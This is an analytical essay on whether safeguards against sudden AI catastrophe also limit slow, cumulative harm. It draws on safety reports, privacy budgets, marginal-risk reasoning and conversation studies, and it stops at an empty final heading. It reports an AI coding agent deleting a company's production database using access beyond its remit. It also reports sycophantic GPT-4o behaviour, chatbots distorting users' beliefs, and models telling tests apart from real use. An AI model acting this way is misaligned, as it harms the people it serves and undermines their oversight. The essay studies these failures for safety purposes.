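# Whether safeguards against sudden AI catastrophes also protect against slow, cumulative harm

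## What are decisive and cumulative AI failures, and what guards against each?

A decisive AI failure is a single act or short event that does catastrophic damage, while a cumulative failure is serious harm that builds up from many acts or effects, each tolerable alone. Most research on AI as a threat to humanity's survival has focused on sudden failures. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe in *Gradual Disempowerment* that deliberate misuse and abrupt action by misaligned AI systems have motivated most of the technical and policy work. How each kind of failure comes about determines how far safeguards against one also protect against the other. Two incidents from 2026 partly illustrate how these failures happen, though neither came anywhere near a catastrophe.

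On 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. According to the founder, Jer Crane, whose account appears in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, did this in nine seconds with a single call to the company's cloud provider, Railway. The agent had been working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the software for testing changes, when it ran into a problem with its credentials. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that it then used an access token whose permissions went far beyond its intended purpose. Railway's system did not require confirmation, and the backups were on the same storage volume as the data. Landymore, in *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire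 Database*, cautions that Crane relies heavily on the model's own explanation, which is weak evidence. The reports also disagree about how lasting the damage from that one call was. Techzine reports that PocketOS could not fully recover the last few months of data, while Landymore writes that Railway eventually restored everything.

The maintainers of curl, a free command-line tool for transferring data, faced cumulative trouble. In January 2026 they stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws. They had received twenty since New Year, seven of them within sixteen hours, and none identified a real vulnerability, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions* (2026). Curl's lead maintainer, Stenberg (2026), writes in *ignore the slop* that invented reports have practically disappeared since the spring. But within a few months the project received hundreds of reports, all with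 some AI involvement and typically accurate. All the key maintainers feel overloaded, and in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) describes them as "brought to the brink of what we can muster". From 26 October 2026 the project wants reporters to file flaws of low or medium severity in public, where more people can share the work. Over 90% of recent submissions fell below high severity. Stenberg concedes that public filing gives attackers a slightly longer window.

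An engineer reviewing PocketOS's systems could have identified and blocked the one call that did the harm. Nobody could have protected curl by blocking a single report, because a typical report was correct, and rejecting it would have left a flaw in place and barely reduced the workload.

### Two hypotheses about existential catastrophe

The fullest account of the distinction concerns the most extreme outcomes, human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024; published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025) contrasts two hypotheses.

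Her decisive hypothesis is that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities, could cause abrupt, large-scale events that kill everyone or lead to a decline from which humanity cannot recover. She finds this view in the philosopher Toby Ord, who reserves the word "catastrophe" for "a single decisive event" rather than a combination of events that is bad in total. In the standard illustration, a thought experiment by Nick Bostrom, a superintelligence with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible removes humans because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain material it could use.

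Under Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, less severe disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this with greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together change the climate. Ord had already contrasted nuclear war with climate change along these lines, but she notes that nobody had applied the contrast to existential risk from AI.

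Kasirzadeh names three differences between the two paths. They concern:

- the source of the disturbance, which is one superintelligence on the decisive path and many AI systems, each causing local disruption, on the accumulative path;
- the way it spreads, since a superintelligence reaches every important part of society quickly, while ordinary systems affect particular clusters of institutions and pass their effects on through selected links;
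- the way the catastrophe develops, with immediate acceleration in one direction on the decisive path, and on the accumulative path a gradual build-up of disruptions that interact and wear down society's capacity to correct itself.

These are differences between models of how a catastrophe could happen. Kasirzadeh supports the models with scenarios, but neither the paperclip story nor her own "perfect storm" shows how likely its path is. In the perfect storm, set in 2040, manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations have already weakened society when an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. She sees no inherent reason to think this path is less plausible than the decisive one, and she asks for computer simulations to test it.

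The scenarios also show that the line between decisive and accumulative failures is less sharp than the names suggest. The paperclip maker takes many steps, acquiring computers, then money, then factories, but its path counts as decisive because a single agent drives all of it. The perfect storm ends with a blackout that would look like a sudden catastrophe to anyone living through it. It counts as accumulative because of a counterfactual claim that a healthier society would have survived the same attack, and such claims are hard to check before or after the event.

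### Three meanings of "cumulative"

Outside Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, "cumulative" covers at least three processes, and a safeguard can work well against one but do nothing against another.

Small harms can add up, as they did for curl, and their combined effect can also exceed the sum of the parts. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes accumulative risk as risk that develops through the repetition, ordering, persistence or feedback of people's exchanges with AI systems. Repetition can make an answer seem more credible, and details a user discloses for separate tasks can reveal much more when combined. The paper proposes these as mechanisms to investigate and stresses that repeated use is often helpful. Risk can also build up across product releases. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) discusses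 the marginal risk of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Marginal risk is the risk that one release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Each addition may seem acceptable while the total grows substantially.

Kasirzadeh describes a different process, erosion, in which damage can stay hidden until something else goes wrong. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of working with it. Such a loss may matter little while the AI system runs well but a great deal when it fails. However, this is one study of one skill. Bengio and colleagues call the further step, from weakened individuals to a society that crosses some threshold, "highly speculative", and add that nobody has empirical methods for measuring such aggregate effects.

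In the third process, which Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment, people lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them. This requires no accumulation of injuries, no later shock and no coordinated bid for power by any AI system. Each replacement may benefit the firm or office that makes it, so a tally of harms could stay close to zero for a long time. Bengio and colleagues use a related term, "passive loss of control", for cases where broad reliance on AI in decisions and other important functions undermines human control.

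Surveys of the field tend to group these harms together. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for instance, classes epistemic erosion, power concentration, mass unemployment, value lock-in and enfeeblement as accumulative systemic risks. Official statistics would show mass unemployment within months, but no comparable series exists for enfeeblement, the decline of people's own abilities as they rely on machines.

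### Speed and the number of acts

Decisive failures are usually fast and cumulative ones usually slow, but the number of acts does not determine the speed of the damage. Many small acts can add up within hours. In Kasirzadeh's example, a small error in automated trading can set off a chain of automated responses that are each unremarkable but together shake a market. A single act can also do its damage slowly. A developer who publishes a model's weights cannot take them back, and misuse may follow over years.

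The difference matters because work on cumulative harm often assumes that people will have time to notice the harm and change course. That is true of climate change and roughly true of curl, whose maintainers changed their rules twice in ten months. But when thousands of AI agents act at machine speed, harm can accumulate before people have time to meet and agree on a response.

### The safeguards and what each assumes

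For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends centralised control modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring of advanced AI development, strict protocols and a coordinated emergency response. For accumulative risks, she recommends a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share data, much as financial regulators track risks to the whole banking system. These institutions depend on more specific safeguards. Worst-case robustness, interpretability and testing before release apply mainly to the AI system and guard chiefly against decisive failures. Societal resilience and trend monitoring apply to the world around it, and people who worry about cumulative failures rely on them most.

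A system has worst-case robustness if it avoids a forbidden kind of behaviour on every input, including inputs that an adversary chooses. Developers work towards this by searching for inputs that make the system misbehave (red-teaming) and training the model against what they find. The approach assumes that someone can state in advance what the system must never do and can recognise a violation. A ban on deleting production databases meets that condition, but no comparable ban would have spared curl's maintainers. Robustness is also still largely a goal. PocketOS had written explicit safety rules into its agent's configuration, but the agent deleted the database anyway. Bengio and colleagues report that developers cannot give robust, quantified assurances that a system will not behave harmfully.

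Interpretability methods examine a model's internal activity to work out what the model represents and computes. In principle, they could expose a hidden aim or a planned deception before the model acts on it. They depend on the danger leaving some trace inside the model, and on the person examining it knowing what that trace looks like.

Pre-deployment testing measures a model's abilities and behaviour before its release or use. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. Testing relies on the assumptions that a model will behave the same way later as it does in tests, and that any danger will appear in the model itself during the test. Bengio and colleagues find that the first assumption is becoming less reliable, because models now more often distinguish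 tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

Societal resilience is the ability of institutions and infrastructure to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks and harms. Against AI-assisted cyberattacks, for example, multi-factor login helps an organisation resist, separate networks help it absorb a breach, offline backups help it recover, and incident reporting helps it adapt before the next attack. An organisation can take these measures without knowing which model will cause the harm, or why. But resilience depends on enough surviving to rebuild from, and it is weakened if the defences fail along with what they protect, as PocketOS's backups did. Bengio and colleagues find little concrete evidence on how well most such measures work against AI-related harms. Many of their examples concern attacks with pathogens or malicious software, so resilience is meant to guard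 against sudden harm as well as slow harm.

Trend monitoring means repeatedly measuring AI use, incidents, abilities or social effects to see how they change. It includes tracking a model's performance and impact after release, reporting incidents, and studying how people across a society use AI. It assumes that the harm will affect something people have chosen to measure, and that they will have enough time to act between the signal and the damage. Li and colleagues explain why both assumptions are uncertain. Gradual change leaves no single striking record to inspect. People bring their own troubles and beliefs to an AI system, so a change in them may have other causes, and an average can hide a group that is suffering. Even good data need interpretation. The number of reports sent to curl rose through 2026, but the count alone would not have shown that worthless reports had given way to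 accurate ones, which the project could no longer dismiss.

Kasirzadeh expects methods to move between the two fields. Her example is interpretability, where work on understandable models for social risks led to the study of models' internal mechanisms for existential ones. But a method can be useful in both fields without protecting against both kinds of failure. A safeguard against one kind works against the other only if it acts on a mechanism that the two share. A confirmation step before every deletion guards against a single destructive command, but it would not have helped curl, whose difficulties involved no such command. A weekly cap on reports would have eased the load on curl, but a cap would not have protected PocketOS, which lost its data to one call, because a cap lets the first call through. Separate backups can protect against both kinds of failure because they guard against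 losing the last good copy, whether to one command or to months of small errors, provided that somebody has kept a copy from before the errors began.

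## Does limiting the harm of each act limit the total?

A limit on the harm of each act does not limit the total harm unless something also limits the number of acts. Suppose a developer could prove that no single act of its system, on any input, does more than some amount of harm H. That would be a stronger worst-case guarantee than any developer can give today, but it would imply only that N acts do at most N × H harm in total.

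Suppose the system performs a million acts a day and each does one ten-thousandth of H. Every act is far below the limit of H, but together they do 100H a day. To keep the daily total down to H, the developer would have to lower the limit on each act to one millionth of H, and halve that if use of the system doubled. The right limit therefore depends on how much the system is used, which the developer doesn't know when it tests the model.

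Even N × H is a reliable ceiling only if the harm of each act includes whatever it adds to the effects of earlier acts. Li and colleagues point out that an earlier action can change a later decision, and that an institution relying repeatedly on similar AI recommendations may reinforce a bias across many cases. An evaluator who examined each recommendation on its own would miss these effects. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, deals with a small version of the problem. An agent reads and writes files in a closed-off folder as it works through a chain of requests, and each step seems benign. At certain turns another model compares the state of the files with a description of an unsafe outcome. This can catch a build-up that checking each step would miss, but only because it all happens in one folder over a few turns, whereas no one can inspect the effects of a million conversations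 in one place.

### A guarantee with a rule of addition

Differential privacy, a mathematical standard for publishing statistics about a group without exposing any one member, does have a rule for adding up privacy losses across queries. The keeper of a database adds random noise to the answer to each query. The method satisfies the standard at level ε if, for any two databases that differ in one person's record and any set of possible answers, the probability of an answer in that set from one database is at most e^ε times the probability from the other. At ε = 0.1 that factor is about 1.105, so one person's data can raise the probability of any answer by at most about 10.5%.

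Under basic composition, k queries at ε each give a total of k × ε. The probability of a series of answers is a product with one factor per answer, so k factors of e^ε multiply to e^(kε). A hundred queries at 0.1 therefore give a total of 10. Since e^10 is about 22,000, the overall guarantee is so loose that it protects hardly anyone, even though each answer alone revealed very little.

The total privacy loss grows as fast as N × H, so differential privacy does not make small losses harmless. But the keeper of the database knows the total. The keeper sets a privacy budget at the start, deducts ε for each answer and stops answering when the budget runs out. This limit holds even if someone bases each question on earlier answers. Tighter rules for adding up the losses let the total grow more slowly, but they add a small probability that the guarantee fails.

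An equivalent for AI harm would need a unit of harm, a count of the acts, and someone who tracks the total and can refuse the next act. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) has all of this on a very small scale, in a method that aims to reduce the risk that a language model reproduces copyrighted text. At each step, the method compares the model's probabilities for the next piece of text with those of a reference model treated as safe, and subtracts the largest divergence from a budget. Any unused budget carries over to later steps, and a proof shows that the divergence of the whole response stays within the total. But the budget covers only one response and resets with the next request.

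For harm in the world, the hardest part of a budget to supply is the unit. The overload of curl's maintainers and a doctor's fading skill have no obvious common measure. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a risk budget for a deployed AI system, defining risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a chosen period. Their method infers the state of the system's data, hardware and model from how the system interacts with its surroundings, and adjusts the system when the estimated risk rises. They concede that it doesn't directly observe harm or its probability. Their guarantees hold under stated assumptions, and they call the division into data, hardware and model a deliberately restricted first approximation. Even if the method works, the budget covers only one system.

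Counting is easier for a company that runs a model on its own servers, since it can log every request. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, notes that monitoring is harder for open-weight models, which people can run on their own computers. No one keeps a total across companies either, so a user who reached the limit with one provider could start again with another. Differential privacy has the same weakness when two agencies publish statistics from the same records. Each agency can stay within its own privacy budget while the privacy losses from both add up for the people in those records.

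### When the small acts are themselves forbidden

Worst-case robustness reduces cumulative harm if each small act is something the system must never do. Fraud and computer intrusion are the clearest cases. A million fraudulent messages do a great deal of damage even if each does little, but a model that refuses to write any of them contributes nothing to the total. A filter that stops only nine in ten attempts still cuts the harm by nine tenths, provided that fraudsters do not try more often or switch to another model. A defence built against catastrophic intrusions can therefore also reduce everyday ones.

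Repeated attempts also make a safeguard more likely to fail at least once. If each attempt to get round a filter has a 1% chance of success, and attempts are independent, somebody who tries a hundred times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. This matters because progress on worst-case robustness has been slow, as Bengio and colleagues report. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. The success rate that developers reported for these attacks within ten attempts fell between May 2024 and August 2025 but remained relatively high.

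An attacker may also split forbidden work into pieces that look permissible, or spread it over several models. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that evaluating models one at a time can understate the risk they pose together. Filters are also not designed to block acts that nobody has forbidden, such as the accurate reports that overloaded curl's maintainers.

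*AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) recommends "turning pointwise safeguards into lifecycle processes". Developers would repeat their red-teaming and safety training for each new version, and track changes in refusals, incidents of bias and jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards). They would also control how much AI-generated text models train on, so that small distortions do not compound. These processes would catch a defence that is slowly failing. But logs of jailbreaks and refusals mostly record what the developer has forbidden, so harm made up of permitted acts would barely appear in them. Logs of bias incidents come closer to recording such harm, provided that somebody can recognise the bias in a single answer.

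The strongest safeguards also cover few subjects. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, company safety frameworks typically concentrate on a narrow set of severe and irreversible risks. When Anthropic activated stricter protections for its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it aimed the new deployment measures at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The measures included classifiers, smaller models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers. Keeping classifiers narrow limits how many harmless requests they block. A classifier that wrongly blocks 1% of a million harmless requests a day blocks ten thousand, and it would block more if it had to judge harms vaguer than help with a nerve agent. But a classifier for weapons doesn't stop slightly bad advice, and at this scale even a low measured rate of harmful conversations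 can mean that many people are affected.

### A safety case that works best when harm takes time

Some safeguards against catastrophe depend on the harm building up slowly. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could argue that its AI assistant adds no more than a tolerable amount of risk. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular setting. This one concerns novices who want the assistant's help in causing large-scale harm, and its working example is the synthesis of a dangerous pathogen.

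The developer first pays a red team to get harmful requests past the safeguards, and records how much time each success costs. It then estimates the yearly harm by multiplying three quantities:

- the number of attempts that novices make in a year;
- the average damage if an attempt succeeds;
- the probability that an attempt succeeds, averaged over how long people are willing to persist.

The calculation treats safeguards as lost time. Say a novice with an unprotected assistant could get the necessary answers in thirty days. If evading the safeguards takes another forty, the novice reaches the same chance of success only on day seventy, and many novices will have given up by then. The developer then subtracts the harm expected without the assistant from the harm expected with it to find how much harm the assistant adds.

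The red team keeps working after release, because many more people can then look for weaknesses. Clymer and colleagues simulate a worst case in which someone suddenly finds a universal jailbreak, which is a technique that gets a full answer to any harmful question. With their illustrative figures, the yearly risk takes three months to cross the threshold, because an attempt by definition takes more than two weeks and may take months. The developer has promised to correct a dangerous deployment within one month by repairing the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access. Account bans work on the same principle, since they respond to a user who keeps making suspicious requests.

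None of this would help against harm done in a few requests, where the developer has to rely on the safeguard stopping the first attempt. Clymer and colleagues concede that their case is hard to justify for such threats, which they leave as an open problem, and that a month is too long if a jailbreak lets somebody cause large-scale harm in a few days. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds, and there was no hostile user to ban.

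This safety case still covers only one kind of slow harm, in which one person works for weeks towards one disaster. The model assumes that nobody succeeds in less than two weeks, and the red team tests only requests that belong to the chosen route to harm. The model's estimate would not increase if a million users each became slightly worse informed.

Even so, the method comes closer to a harm budget than a limit on each act does. It counts attempts and expresses harm in yearly deaths or money, and the developer can restrict access when the estimate gets too high. In principle, somebody could do the same for small, tolerated acts, but the harm would be hard to estimate. Clymer and colleagues describe their version as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It also treats every attempt as independent of the others, which is wrong for harms that reinforce one another.

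### Twenty acceptable releases

The added harm that this developer calculates is the assistant's marginal risk, which depends on the world used for comparison. It may be large compared with a world that has no modern AI, but close to zero compared with one that already has several similar assistants.

Suppose each new release raises the existing risk by 5%. After twenty releases, the risk is 1.05^20, or about 2.65, times the original.

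| Release | Risk added, compared with the world just before it | Total increase since before the first release |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5% | 5% |
| 5th | 5% | 28% |
| 10th | 5% | 63% |
| 20th | 5% | 165% |

A rule that rejected any release adding more than 10% to existing risk would allow all twenty. A rule that capped the total rise at 50% above the original level would stop the ninth. Both the 5% figure and the assumption that nothing reduces the risk between releases are only illustrations. The assumption is most realistic for open-weight models, since a company can retire only the models it hosts.

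Bengio and colleagues cite two works for their warning that total risk can grow in this way. One, a 2025 paper by Ajuzieogu on ResearchGate, proposes economic frameworks for pricing long-term uncertainty about AI. The other is a 2025 workshop paper by Alaga and Chen, apparently the one the conference lists as *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. Alaga and Chen find that AI developers' safety policies are inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI (for example, one with the technology of 2023) or with the riskiest models already available. They argue that the second comparison can make every model look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. They base this argument on how the rule works in the text of the policies, and do not measure how risk has grown over any actual series of releases.

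Such a measurement would be difficult. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) designed a framework for assessing the marginal risk of open models and found existing research insufficient to establish that risk for threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still calls it unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones. The arithmetic of the compounding argument is sound, but nobody knows whether the true figure per release is 5%, 0.5% or zero.

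There are still good reasons to use marginal risk. If a model offers only what people can already get elsewhere, withholding it may prevent very little. Marginal risk is also easier to assess than absolute risk. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) observe in *MARIA* that when an organisation wants to replace an existing process with an AI system, the true outcomes of both are often unavailable, because they come late, cost too much to establish or cannot be known. The organisation can still compare the two. This is sensible for a single replacement, but it becomes a problem over a long series of decisions in which each takes the result of the last as its starting point.

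*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) shows how easily that happens. It recommends the most intensive evaluation for open models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter measures for those well below them. As the best closed models improve, a model with the same abilities moves from the strict category to the lenient one, although it may be no less dangerous. The framework acknowledges that a comparison at release cannot determine how much harm a model will lead to, since users can later retrain it and weaken its protections.

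### Competitors as the baseline

Companies can also use marginal risk to justify weaker safeguards on models they have already released. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework at that time allowed it to reduce safeguards if another developer had released a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection. The change could not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI had to announce it, and its safeguards had to remain stronger than the competitor's. Anthropic reasoned in its framework that the increase in risk attributable to Anthropic would be small.

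Williams and colleagues doubt that total risk would stay level. The risk from deliberate misuse would do so only if criminals knew about the competitor's weaker model, could easily switch to it and gained nothing from using both. The reasoning is weaker still for accidents, such as bad health advice, because the harm grows with the number of people exposed (N × H), and a second company that relaxes its safeguards exposes its own users too. For loss of control, two models that each carry a 1% chance of disaster roughly double the probability. Williams and colleagues also describe two ways standards could fall. One careless company could set off a rapid race to the bottom, or many companies could each make a small, defensible reduction that nobody notices.

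Marginal risks can also add up to far less than the total. A reply to a comment on the forum post *marginal risk is bs* gives the example of three developers who are each independently 80% likely to cause a disaster. The chance that at least one does so is 99.2%. Without one of them it is still 96%, so all three can truthfully claim a marginal risk of only 3.2 percentage points, about thirty times lower than the total. The commenter had reasoned that with three to ten leading developers, the marginal risk from one should be only three to ten times lower than the total. Williams and colleagues give a legal parallel in which a worker develops cancer after working in five asbestos mines, where exposure in any two would have been enough. Removing any one mine would not have prevented the cancer, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold each of them liable.

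The previous edition of the safety report, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), gives the obvious remedy: companies or regulators must set a threshold of tolerable risk before they begin comparing, so that small additions count against a fixed limit. This has the same difficulties as the harm budget, including the need for somebody who can see the total, much as rules can make each bank safe without making the banking system safe. The release that crosses the threshold may also add no more risk than the first one did, just as the query that exhausts a privacy budget may be as innocuous as all the earlier ones. Its developer could fairly complain, but so could every later developer, and accepting all their complaints would abolish the threshold.

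The same edition mentions that strengthening society's defences as models improve can also keep the total down. In the example of twenty releases, the risk would hold steady if defences cut it by just under 5% after each release.

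## Can testing before release find slow harms?

A limit on total risk is of little use unless developers can estimate, before releasing a model, how much risk it will add. Tests can supply only part of that estimate for slow harms. They can show that a model flatters people or makes their decisions for them, if someone thinks to check, but not how a year of such conversations affects a person, because nobody has used an unreleased model for that long. Most of what researchers know about how often assistants do these things comes from real use.

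### What 1.5 million conversations contained

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot on Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two had helped to write *Gradual Disempowerment*. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. A transcript rarely reveals what somebody values, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, in three forms:

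- reality distortion, where the assistant could lead a user to false beliefs, for example by confirming that relatives and intelligence services are stalking them;
- value judgement distortion, where the user hands moral judgements to the assistant, for example by asking whether a partner is abusive and accepting the verdict;
- action distortion, where the user hands over decisions or acts that express their values, for example by sending romantic messages that the assistant wrote word for word.

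A small model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest on each form, from none to severe. People also rated a set of conversations, and over 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of theirs. This supports the broad picture, but it is weaker evidence that the model can tell moderate from severe, since those are only one level apart.

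Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion potential, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues assume that a large chatbot has 100 million conversations a day and calculate that it would have about 76,000 such cases daily at that rate. They expect rates to differ between companies.

They also looked for signs that the potential had turned into harm. In 0.048% of conversations, a user appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and some of these users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In 0.018%, a user appeared to have acted against their own values, typically by sending a message the assistant had drafted and then regretting it. Both figures are probably too low, since a user who regrets a message may never return to tell the chatbot.

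A rate per conversation doesn't measure how many users have severe conversations. If a user has ten conversations a week, each with an independent 0.076% chance of being severe, the chance of at least one severe conversation in a year is about a third. If severe conversations cluster in people who return every day with the same fear, far fewer users are affected, but each of them has many such conversations. The study examined each conversation separately for privacy reasons, so its results are consistent with either pattern.

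It is also hard to tell whether the problem is growing. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues measured the trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but a new model alone should have caused a jump, and the rise took several months. A shift towards riskier subjects can't explain all of the rise either, because the share also rose within those subjects.

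Sharma and colleagues do not settle on a cause for the rise. People may have become more willing to tell Claude about their troubles, or different people may have started leaving ratings. The rise could even come from better models, because if fewer users complain about basic errors, ratings of conversations about personal troubles make up a larger share of the total.

### How many test conversations are enough?

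Ordinary sampling can find severe cases even when they occur in one in 1,300 conversations. If each test conversation has a probability p of containing a severe case, the probability that n independent conversations contain none is (1 − p)^n. The table uses the rate for severe reality distortion potential, p = 0.00076.

| Test conversations | Expected severe cases | Chance of meeting none |
|---|---|---|
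| 1,000 | 0.76 | 47% |
| 4,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 7.6 | 0.05% |
| 100,000 | 76 | practically zero |

Comparing the rates of two models takes a larger sample than finding a single case. If a new model doubled the rate, 10,000 conversations would contain about 15 severe cases on average, up from about 8. But because of chance, the count would usually fall between 3 and 13 for the old model and between 8 and 23 for the new one, so a tester could easily miss the change. With 100,000 conversations, the expected counts would be 76 and 152, and the difference would be clear.

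If the grader wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand, 10,000 conversations produce ten false alarms on top of the eight real cases. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares this to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Developers can, however, concentrate on subjects where trouble is common instead of sampling at random. On Claude.ai, about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, against under 1% of those on software development, which made up around 40% of use. OpenAI goes further and selects cases likely to make its models fail. This kind of test can't show how often failures happen in use, but a thousand or so conversations are enough to compare two models.

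This assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones and that the grader knows what to look for. These assumptions are a bigger problem than rarity, because users often like the conversations that cause slow harm, many of them look fine individually, and some effects take weeks to appear.

### When users approve

Companies use people's ratings to train models and to judge whether a new version is better. For all three forms, rated Claude.ai conversations with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. So did conversations in which a user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief. Approval fell well below average only where users seemed to have acted or judged against their own values, and many of them said they regretted it. Developers can therefore use ratings to detect harm that users have noticed, but ratings are misleading about harm that users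 haven't noticed. Sharma and colleagues add that people rated whole conversations, and that nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer.

They also tested a preference model, which predicts which answers people would prefer and scores a chatbot's answers during training. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering reply, and kept the 360 most likely to get one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each, and the preference model picked the highest-scoring answer from samples of increasing size. The share of disempowering answers among its picks changed little as the samples grew, which suggests that the model neither strongly rewards nor strongly penalises them.

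Anthropic had trained this preference model to reward helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, which may be why it did not favor such answers, even though users seemed to like them. But using it to train a chatbot would not reliably remove them either. The conversations were artificial, and the grader sometimes classified answers differently for no apparent reason.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

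On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

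OpenAI published a fuller account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of memory and fresher data. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Small changes that each seem acceptable can therefore add up to harm within a single model, as well as across a series of releases.

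Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests generally gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but their concern was more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. The company gave the good results more weight than the testers' vague concerns and released the new version.

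Within days of the release, OpenAI could see from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then began adding a sycophancy test to its release process. It also promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when the A/B results look good, to give hands-on testing more weight, and to offer some models to volunteers first.

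OpenAI's staff could see the fault after two days of use, and a set of well-chosen prompts, or perhaps a measure of sycophancy inside the model, would probably have revealed it before release. The slow harm would have been the update's effect on people if it had stayed, and OpenAI withdrew it before anybody could measure that. So this case doesn't prove that tests can't find slow harms.

### From harm in use to release test

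When OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, it was already researching emotional reliance on its models, but that research was not part of its release process. In October 2025 the company added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. It worked with clinicians to define the problem, which includes exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. It estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed possible signs of heightened attachment. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people.

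According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the August version of ChatGPT's default model avoided disallowed answers on emotional reliance in 50.7% of test cases, and the October version did so in 97.6%. On a companion test about delusions, psychosis and mania, the score rose from 27.3% to 92.6%. Neither test existed when the August version launched, so OpenAI ran both on it afterwards.

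Part of the jump comes from the method. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which guaranteed a low starting score, and it used the same definitions to train the new version and to track its performance. Clinicians who reviewed answers to difficult conversations about emotional reliance found 42% fewer undesired answers from the new version than from GPT-4o. That is still a substantial improvement, though the clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, depending on the kind of case.

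Developers have since kept and extended such tests. OpenAI included both new tests in its safety review of GPT-5.1. For an update to GPT-5.6 in August 2026, it used simulated users to test responses on mental health and, for the first time, tested the model against separate standards for users under 18. Anthropic tests its models in multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of these scenarios, compared with 56% for the earlier Opus 4.1.

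OpenAI added release tests for sycophancy and emotional reliance after the public had encountered both problems. It would be too dangerous for a developer to learn from public use that a model helps people build biological weapons. When harm builds slowly, a developer can learn from the first users and still protect most of the others. But the first users are still harmed, and the method works only if somebody notices the harm and the developer can still withdraw or change the model.

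### Conversations that look fine one at a time

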